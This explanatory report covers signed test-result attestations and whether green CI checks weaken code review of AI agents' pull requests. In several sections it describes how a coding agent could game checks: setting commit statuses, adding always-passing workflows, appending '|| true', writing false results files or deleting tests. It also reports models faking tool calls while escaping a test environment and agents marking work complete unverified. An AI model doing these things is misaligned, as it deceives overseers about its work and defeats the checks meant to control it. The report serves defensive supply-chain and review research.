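Suppose CI builds the online shop into a package, runs its 31 tests and records the result. A real attestation is a JSON file that gives both type fields as web addresses, but its contents would look roughly like this:

```
_type:            in-toto Statement, version 1
subject:
  name:           shop-2.4.0.tar.gz
  digest:         sha256 <64-character digest>
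predicateType:    in-toto test-result, version 0.1
predicate:
  result:         PASSED
  configuration:
    name:         pytest.ini
    digest:       sha256 <64-character digest>
  url:            <address of the CI run>
  passedTests:    test_free_shipping_at_50, test_full_refund, ... (31 names)
  warnedTests:    none
  failedTests:    none
```

Every in-toto attestation has the same four outer fields. The subject identifies the software by its digest, so a result for one package can't pass as the result for another. The predicate contains the actual claim, and the predicate type identifies what kind of claim it is. autogov's *predicate* (2026), part of the documentation of an open-source tool that writes this format, explains the fields inside:

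- `result` is PASSED, WARNED or FAILED.
- `configuration` lists the settings used for the run. The format requires the field but allows an empty list. A digest here lets a reader find out whether the agent changed `pytest.ini`.
- `url` is an optional link to the run, which helps only as long as the CI service keeps the log.
- `passedTests`, `warnedTests` and `failedTests` hold the names of the tests. autogov puts skipped tests under `warnedTests`, which is more informative than GitHub's practice of reporting a skipped job as a success.

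The predicate has no field for the number of tests that should have run, the test runner's exit status or any earlier attempts. Its existing fields allow a tool to record PASSED with three empty lists, which would repeat the mistake of the release gate that passed without running its checks.

Tests often run on source code, but customers receive a package, so the shop has to choose which one to name as the attestation's subject. GitHub's *actions/attest*, which signs attestations in GitHub's CI service, accepts SHA-256 and SHA-512 digests, so the shop can't give it a 40-character commit hash directly. If the shop attests the package, a reader needs a second attestation, called build provenance, to find out which commit the package came from.

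A guest post published by SLSA (2025), a project that sets standards for protecting software from tampering before it reaches users, demonstrates such a chain for a real JavaScript package. It uses synthetic attestations for the package's source, build and release. A program checks that the build used the verified commit and produced the released package, then signs a summary that customers can check on its own. The example has no test step, but a team could add one in the same way.

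### How signing and verification work

The signer puts the attestation in an envelope with one or more signatures. Changing even one test name afterwards makes the signature invalid.

An agent that found a long-lived signing key could sign anything. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, avoids this by issuing short-lived certificates. The CI job proves its identity to Sigstore and receives a certificate that names the workflow. GitHub uses the public Sigstore service for public repositories and its own private instance for the rest. According to GitHub's *Introducing Artifact Attestations* (2024), this approach places trust in the security of the team's GitHub account instead of in keys the team has to manage. Someone who takes over the account could therefore sign false results.

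To verify the shop's test result, a customer has to:

1. compute the package's digest and find it in the subject
2. check the signature and the certificate
3. check that the certificate names the expected workflow
4. check that the predicate type is a test result
5. read the result and compare the passed tests with a list of the tests that should have run

Users can easily forget to check which workflow signed a result. Anyone can get a certificate from the public Sigstore service, so a valid signature alone shows only that someone signed it. If the user doesn't name a signer, autogov (2026) prints a warning but accepts any valid signature.

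The predicate type is also easy to overlook. Attested Delivery's *Production Readiness Attestation Gates* (2026), a draft guide to using attestations for release decisions, notes that GitHub's `gh attestation verify` command checks for build provenance by default. A customer who doesn't specify another type may learn who built the package but nothing about its tests. Even with the right type, a valid signature doesn't mean the tests passed, because CI can also sign a failed result.

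Some teams also want to reject old results, which requires a reliable date. Attested Delivery warns that version 1 of Rekor, Sigstore's public log of signatures, takes the time from its own clock, which outsiders can't verify. Version 2 gets the time from a separate timestamp service.

### SLSA levels and current support

SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, grades how well a build resists tampering. SLSA's *Build* page defines four levels:

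| Level | Requirement | Focus |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | None |
| L1 | A record of how the package was built | Mistakes and documentation |
| L2 | A signed record from a hosted build platform | Tampering after the build |
| L3 | A hardened build platform | Tampering during the build |

These levels describe only the build, so a package can reach L3 without being tested. The distinction between L2 and L3 still helps in judging a test result. A signature stops an agent from editing the result afterwards, but only isolation can stop the agent's code from interfering while the tests run.

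SLSA (2025) announced version 1.2 of the standard in November, which added a Source Track for how people write, review and manage code. The track's highest level requires at least two trusted people to agree to each change to a protected branch. This makes it possible to attest that a review took place, but not that it was done well.

The test-result format is younger and less settled. It wasn't in the list of in-toto types that SLSA (2023) gave that May, and it is still at version 0.1. The in-toto project describes its whole attestation framework as under development.

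Several tools support signed test results, but the support is limited. autogov converts JUnit XML reports, which most test runners can write. Xygeni's *Attestation format* page lists test results among the types the company's security product supports. Carabiner Systems' *beaker* runs a project's tests and attests the results, but it is experimental and works only with Go. Test results aren't among the built-in types that Red Hat's *Provenance and attestations* lists for cosign, Sigstore's signing tool, so users have to supply the type's full identifier. The existence of these tools doesn't show how many teams produce such attestations.

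### Who can set a check or change the workflow

Most projects rely on the green tick beside a commit rather than a signed test result. GitHub lets anyone with write access set that tick through its API, so an agent with a developer's credentials could mark a commit as tested without running CI.

If the shop accepts the required "tests" check only from its CI app, a "tests" status that the agent sets doesn't count, and the merge stays blocked until the app reports a pass.

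The protection is weaker if the named app is GitHub Actions, GitHub's own CI service, because it runs every workflow in the repository. An agent that can add a workflow could create another job called "tests" that always succeeds, and its result would still come from the named app. The project therefore also has to control changes to its workflow files.

CI services often take the workflow from the proposed version of the code, so that developers can try out workflow changes. A patch can then change both the program and the rules for testing it, for example by adding `|| true` after the test command. The team can require a designated person to approve any change to a workflow file.

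For stronger protection, the team can keep the workflow in a separate repository that the agent can't change. The signing certificate can identify the workflow by its repository, file name and commit, and a verifier that requires that identity will reject results from a workflow the agent edited or added. However, the trusted workflow still runs tests and reads settings from the agent's patch, so the team also needs protected copies of the existing tests.

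Signing should happen in a separate job from the tests. In a GitHub workflow, permission to request a signing certificate applies to a whole job, so if the tests run in that job, code in the patch could request a certificate too. The tests can instead run in a job without the permission and pass their results file to another job for signing. autogov's own releases similarly keep the signing keys out of reach of the build steps.

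The results file is still a weak point because code in the patch runs alongside the test runner and could write a false report, which the second job would then sign. The signature would be valid, so someone has to look for the problem in the code. Changes to the test runner's startup code deserve particular attention, even if the agent did not intend to interfere with the tests.

CI also depends on components that the project's developers didn't write. SLSA says build platforms are hard to secure because they have many connected layers, and it has drafted another track for checking where those layers came from. A tampered component that CI downloads could change the test results before the job signs them. Identifying each component by its exact commit prevents unnoticed replacements, but the team then has to install security fixes deliberately. GitHub's examples for its signing component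 instead use version tags such as "v4", which are convenient but can later point to different code.

### What a valid signature leaves open

Kainan and Hershman (2026) observe in *Agentic process evidence* that a valid signature shows who produced a record, but not that the record is complete or true. The table applies this to the shop, assuming the verifier follows all five steps except the comparison with a list of expected tests.

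| What happened | Does verification reveal it? | What else would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent edited the result after the run | Yes, the signature is invalid | |
| The result belongs to an earlier package | Yes, the digests differ | |
| The tests failed twice, and CI signed only the third run | No | A record of every attempt |
| The patch deleted two refund tests | No | A list of expected tests that the agent can't change |
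| The patch wrote a false results file | No | A review of the code that runs during the tests |
| A test expects a shipping fee on an order of exactly 50 euros | No | A comparison with the requirement |

More signatures don't solve these problems if the signers share a mistake. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (November 2026) proposes a ladder of evidence for research done with coding agents. At the highest level, independent parties attest that they regenerated the result with multiple agents. The paper calls this the strongest possible check on the agents' role, but warns that the agents may still have introduced identical bugs.

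### Signed records of agents' work

Some recent proposals call for signing a record of the agent's work as well as the test result. Kainan and Hershman, of the software company JFrog, suggest one attestation for each commit. Software outside the agent's reach would save the prompts, commands and outputs of every session that affected the commit. The attestation would contain digests of those logs and name the person accountable for the change. A release gate could then reject any commit without a valid attestation.

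Kainan and Hershman mention an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI models broke out of an isolated cybersecurity test. A review of the incident found faked tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The setting was far from ordinary coding, but the finding is a good reason not to rely on logs that an agent could have written itself. Kainan and Hershman describe a design and don't report results from a working system.

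*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) would require an agent to collect signed statements from CI, code review and a security scan before it deploys a program. Each statement contains an expiry time and the identifier of the deployment request it applies to, so the agent can't reuse an old approval. *CAVA* (2026) addresses the related problem of defining exactly which action such a record refers to.

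*Assay* (2026) goes beyond checking who signed by tying evidence to a particular state of the code, so the evidence lapses when the code changes. It rejected all three test cases with broken code. The exit status caught a real test run that failed, a plausibility check caught a fake test command, and a "monotonicity" rule caught the deletion of a failing test. A signature alone would miss the fake command and the deleted test, but three cases can't show how often Assay would catch such problems in real projects or block legitimate work.

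The most detailed figures come from *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026), which analysed 45 real coding sessions with 20,577 tool executions. It estimates that 23.4% of code-editing episodes ended without any independent verification after the last edit (95% confidence interval 17.1% to 35.7%). Of the to-do items that agents marked complete after editing, 57.8% had no proof between the edit and the completion. In these cases, CI would have to run a new test before it had anything useful to sign. The figures don't measure whether signed records lead to better software.

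### A small team and a regulated supplier

For three developers who share one repository, signing test results probably adds little, because they can open the CI run on GitHub, which they already trust with their code. They get most of the benefit from running the tests in CI, accepting the required check only from the CI app, and having a person approve changes to workflow files.

Signing takes only a few extra lines in the workflow. GitHub includes it in every plan for public repositories but requires an Enterprise Cloud plan for private ones. The team could use cosign with the public Sigstore service instead, but the names of its repository and workflow would appear in the public log. Unless someone outside the team needs the proof, the developers would usually do better to spend the time on their tests.

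A company that supplies software to hospitals gains more from signed results. Its customers can't open its CI runs, and an auditor may ask about a release years later, after the CI service has deleted the log. With a signed result, both can check that the supplier's workflow recorded passes for the named tests on the exact package they have. They can do this offline if they have saved the necessary certificates.

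The supplier also has to keep the logs, the test code and the container image, because the attestation contains only the names of the tests. Someone has to keep the list of trusted workflows up to date and decide what happens when an attestation is missing. If an urgent security fix has to go out without an attestation, the supplier should sign a record of who approved the exception and why.

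## Code review before and after continuous integration: do green checks reduce scrutiny?

Even if the record of a test run is trustworthy, someone still has to compare the tests with the requirement. In most projects the reviewer does this, and usually sees the green tick for passing tests before reading any code. Seeing the tick first could free the reviewer to think about harder questions, or it could make the patch look finished. Most research on this predates coding agents, so it concerns code written by people.

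### Less discussion after projects adopted CI

Cassee, Vasilescu and Serebrenik (2020), in *The silent helper*, studied 685 GitHub projects that had adopted Travis CI. They looked for busy projects, with more than 1,000 general comments on pull requests. They used a regression discontinuity design, fitting one trend to the months before the projects' first Travis builds and another to the months after, and looked for a jump or a change of slope between the two.

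Developers discussed pull requests less once continuous integration was in place. Changes in how often contributors updated their pull requests did not explain the drop, so Cassee and colleagues conclude that developers did the same amount of work with less communication.

Suppose a change to the online shop breaks a refund test. Before CI, a reviewer might run the tests and comment on the failure. With CI, the contributor sees the failed check and fixes the code before anyone comments. The number of updates stays the same and there is one fewer comment, with no loss of scrutiny. But a reviewer who sees a green check and skims the patch also leaves fewer comments, so even a large drop in comments doesn't show which of the two happened.

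The effects of CI on code review that developers describe are mostly harmless. *The Impact of a Continuous Integration Service on the Delivery Time*, a 2023 study, collected 578 remarks from developers on CI and code review. In 58% of them, developers said that CI affects review, and in 15% that it doesn't. Some said it lets them concentrate on logic, security and design. But few people would volunteer that they read less carefully, so these remarks are weak evidence that CI doesn't have that effect.

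Before-and-after comparisons can also lead readers to attribute changes to CI that would have happened anyway. Baltes, Knack and colleagues (2018), in *(No) Influence of Continuous Integration on the Commit Activity in GitHub Projects*, found that merges rose after projects adopted CI, but they also rose in projects that had not adopted it. Discussion might similarly fall as a project ages and its contributors get to know one another.

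### Comments after passed and failed builds

Rahman and Roy (2018), in *Impact of Continuous Integration on Code Reviews*, compared builds by result rather than by period. They analysed about 578,000 builds of pull requests and concluded that passed builds encourage more review than failed ones. In 18% of the pull requests with reviews, the number of review comments changed after a passed build, compared with about 10% after a failed or errored one.

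However, there were also far more passed builds. Dividing the reviewed builds by all builds with the same result gives a different picture:

| Build result | Builds | Share with review comments |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 400,747 | 41.0% |
| Failed | 94,571 | 41.3% |
| Errored | 78,991 | 34.5% |
| Canceled | 3,984 | 34.3% |

Passed and failed builds were about equally likely to have comments, so these data provide little evidence that a pass attracts or deters reviewers. The timing of comments is also hard to interpret. One developer in the 2023 study said "we do not even start reviews before CI is green". In a team that works this way, nearly every comment follows a pass, but the pass only affects when the review starts.

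### How reviewers treat test files

If reviewers rely on a green check, it matters whether anyone has read the tests behind it. In *When Testing Meets Code Review*, Spadini, Aniche and colleagues (2018) examined more than 300,000 reviews from three large open-source projects and interviewed 12 developers. When a change contained both production and test files, reviewers commented on 43% of the production files and 29% of the test files. The odds of a comment were 1.9 times as high for production files.

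When reviews contained only test files, reviewers commented on 48% of them, slightly more than the 44% for production files reviewed alone, so the gap didn't come from a general lack of interest in tests. Reviewers seem to give tests less attention when they also have production code to review, as they usually do in a pull request from a coding agent. Test files were no safer to ignore, since knowing whether a file contained tests was almost no help in predicting whether it had a defect.

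Spadini and colleagues also classified 600 comments on test files. Their percentages imply that only about 20 concerned a wrong or poorly chosen assertion. One interviewee wanted to read the tests first but found them too poor, because developers "test what they implemented and not what they should have implemented". Language models make the same mistake when they write tests from buggy code.

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions*, repeated the analysis on six large GitHub projects and compared reviews before and after each project adopted GitHub Actions. Production files again received more comments than test files, with an odds ratio of 1.54. Across all six projects, adopting GitHub Actions did not significantly shift reviewers' attention between production and test files. Without the code editor VSCode, whose reviewers hardly ever comment on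 tests, the odds ratio rose by about 39% in favour of production files immediately after adoption, with no clear trend afterwards.

Sun and colleagues excluded VSCode after seeing how much it differed, which makes the result less convincing. Their abstract describes a "sharp pivot toward production code," which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports. The clearest declines came from two projects that had an established habit of reviewing tests, the data library Pandas and the data-processing system Spark. In both, comments on test files fell immediately after the change, and in Spark they kept falling. The researchers suspect that automation displaced human review there. In three of the other projects, reviewers commented on tests so rarely that there was little room for a decline.

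Large projects like these had probably run automated tests on other services before GitHub Actions, so the study is better evidence about the effect of making automation more visible than about the effect of introducing CI. All of these studies also count comments, which can miss scrutiny when a reviewer reads a good test carefully and has nothing to say about it.

### What happens to agents' pull requests

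Studies of agents' pull requests have found that check results correlate with merging. According to *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), each additional failed CI check lowers the odds of a merge by about 15%. A 70% chance of being merged would fall to about 66% with one failed check and 59% with three. The number of review comments had no statistically significant link to merging.

This is a correlation. A maintainer may reject a patch because of the failed check itself, or because they found the fault that caused the failure. Many projects also block merging until required checks pass, so the reviewer may have had no choice. Merging doesn't prove that a patch is correct, either. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) measures merge rates and the time to a decision, but doesn't use later reversals as a main outcome.

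Studies disagree on what counts as green. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) treats a pull request as passing only if every check ended in "success", so a single skipped check makes it a failure, even though GitHub would not block it.

There is less evidence on whether reviewers look at agents' tests. Haque, Ingale and Csallner (2026), in *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?*, found that agents' pull requests with tests were larger and took longer to complete than those without, but had similar merge rates. Banik and colleagues, who found a modest link between strong assertions and merging, also found that pull requests with the strongest assertions received 2.4 times as many reviews and comments as those with only weak ones. The ratio was still 1.7 among small pull requests, so size doesn't fully explain the difference. But the count covers the whole pull request, so the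 extra comments may have been about the production code.

*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) uses company records to describe three months of work at Bashi AI, a financial software startup where Manji is the technical lead. The company required a passing check and an approval from someone other than the author. In the last two weeks of the study, all 263 merges into the main branch met both conditions, apart from automatic dependency updates, which Manji counted separately. But for 71 of them, the only approval came from an AI agent using Manji's account.

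The agent first reviewed the code, then usually ran a script that submitted the approval only if every check had passed. Manji made some of the approval decisions personally and left others to the agent, but kept no record of who made each one. An outsider would see two safeguards, a test result and a second person's judgment, although some of the merges may not have been reviewed by any person.

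Manji also asked the company's two engineers how they review. One leaves line-by-line reading, test runs and the CI status to agents and CI, then checks the agents' findings. The other reads the tests that the agent wrote. Both said review was most useful when they tried the change against something outside the patch, such as real data or boundary values. In one case, a test passed in CI but failed three of the five times an engineer ran it, and the engineer called it "green by luck". An engineer who relied on the CI pass would have missed that fault, although two people can't show what reviewers in general do.

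### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have shown reviewers the same agent-written code with different check results. The maintainers in METR's study knew that the patches had passed an automated grader and still rejected many of them, so a pass doesn't stop people from finding faults when asked to look. However, the study had no comparison group of maintainers who didn't know the patches had passed.

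An experiment could use agents' patches that all pass the project's tests, half of them correct and half with a known fault. The researchers would randomly show each reviewer either a green tick or no mark. They would not show a red cross, because it would be false for these patches and reviewers could discover that by running the tests. They would record how long each review took, which test files the reviewer opened, how many faulty patches the reviewer caught and how many correct ones they rejected.

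The green check saved reviewers effort if those who saw it finished sooner and caught just as many faults, but it reduced their scrutiny if they caught fewer. The experiment would require a lot of skilled labour. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 50% to 40% in the faults caught, it would need nearly 400 reviews of faulty patches in each group, and more if each reviewer judged several patches.

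In the closest existing research, *Studying the Impact of Risk Assessment Analytics on Risk Awareness*, Yu, Cogo and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when reviewers see an estimate of how risky a change is. They argue that a change may get too little attention if reviewers underestimate its risk. A green check could plausibly cause such an underestimate, but people may respond differently to this reassurance than to a warning about risk.

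### When time is short

A maintainer with 20 pull requests and one free hour can't read everything, so it may be sensible to trust the ones with green checks. That depends on how much more likely working code is to pass the tests than broken code.

The earlier example had 1,000 patches, 600 of them correct. The informative test in the table is the one from that example, with a ratio of 3.2, and the uninformative test passes 95% of all patches, whether correct or wrong. Suppose the maintainer merges only passing patches, never rejects a correct one in review, and catches half of the wrong ones in a careful review but 30% in a hasty one.

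| Tests | Review | Wrong patches merged | Merged patches that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Careful | 200 | 75% |
| Informative | Careful | 60 | 90% |
| Informative | Hasty | 84 | 87% |
| Informative | None | 120 | 83% |
| Uninformative | Careful | 190 | 75% |
| Uninformative | Hasty | 266 | 68% |

If the tests are informative, a maintainer who merges every passing patch without reading it still does better than a careful reviewer who has no tests, so losing some scrutiny to save time is reasonable. A green check is worse than no check when the tests are uninformative and the check makes the maintainer hasty.

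The figures are invented, but the likelihood ratios measured for agents' own tests were only 1.04 to 1.11, and a ratio of 1 would make a pass uninformative. If 60% of an agent's patches are correct, a maintainer who wants 95% of the patches merged unread to be correct needs a ratio of about 13. If 90% are correct, a ratio of about 2 is enough. Trusting a green check therefore makes most sense for routine changes that agents rarely get wrong, in code that people other than the agent have tested well. It also makes more sense where mistakes are easy to fix, such as a wrong label on a page rather than a wrong refund.

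*Unveiling the Relationship Between Continuous Integration and Code Review*, by Silva, Silva and colleagues, reports something similar to the bottom row of the table. Teams in ten closed-source projects named poor testing strategies among the CI problems that can delay reviews, overload reviewers and let faults through. These were the teams' impressions, and the researchers didn't measure how many faults got through.

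Relying on a green check is easiest to defend when a person has already reviewed the same change. At Bashi AI, GitHub cancelled 106 approvals because the code had changed since the review. In 29 of those cases, the new commit only brought the branch up to date with main. One engineer said that approving an unchanged patch again took almost no effort. A fresh CI run is probably more useful than a second approval in such cases.

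### Showing more than a tick

A single mark hides most of what a reviewer needs to estimate the strength of a pass. For the shop's patch, CI could show something like this:

```
Ran:          29 of 31 tests, on the latest commit
Skipped:      2 refund tests (payment service unavailable)
New test:     order of 50 euros -> fee is 0
              fails on the old code
Old tests:    no assertions removed
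Not covered:  checkout page
```

The reviewer can now see that nobody has tested refunds, and can compare the new assertion with the customer's complaint without opening a file.

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, published in 2026, describes an audit that stopped running without reporting a failure, and a report that left checks without a result out of its pass rate. The person running the project also recreated faults to see whether the tests would fail. The results of doing so are good evidence to include alongside a pass.

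A merge script at Bashi AI once recorded four merges as green because it read each pull request's combined status instead of the required check. That check had failed for three of them and hadn't started for the fourth. The team also changed which jobs the required check covered while keeping its name, "test", and one set of database security tests ran only after merging. Manji therefore recommends recording which jobs a check covered at the time.

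Milanese and colleagues suggest that agents report which existing tests exercise the changed code and whether they updated them. This would expose an omission that a list of new tests can't show. They also recommend that reviewers quickly check whether a modified test still contains an assertion and, when a pull request only adds tests, which part of the code those tests run. Sun and colleagues suggest that review tools display coverage gaps and how unreliable a test has been.

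Neither group measured whether such a display changes what reviewers do. It could help them find the untested refund code, or its six reassuring lines could make them trust the patch even more than a tick does. Reviewers may also stop reading the details after seeing them on many harmless changes. A short display listing only skipped tests, removed assertions and uncovered code would reduce that risk. Researchers could test it by adding a third group to the experiment with the tick.
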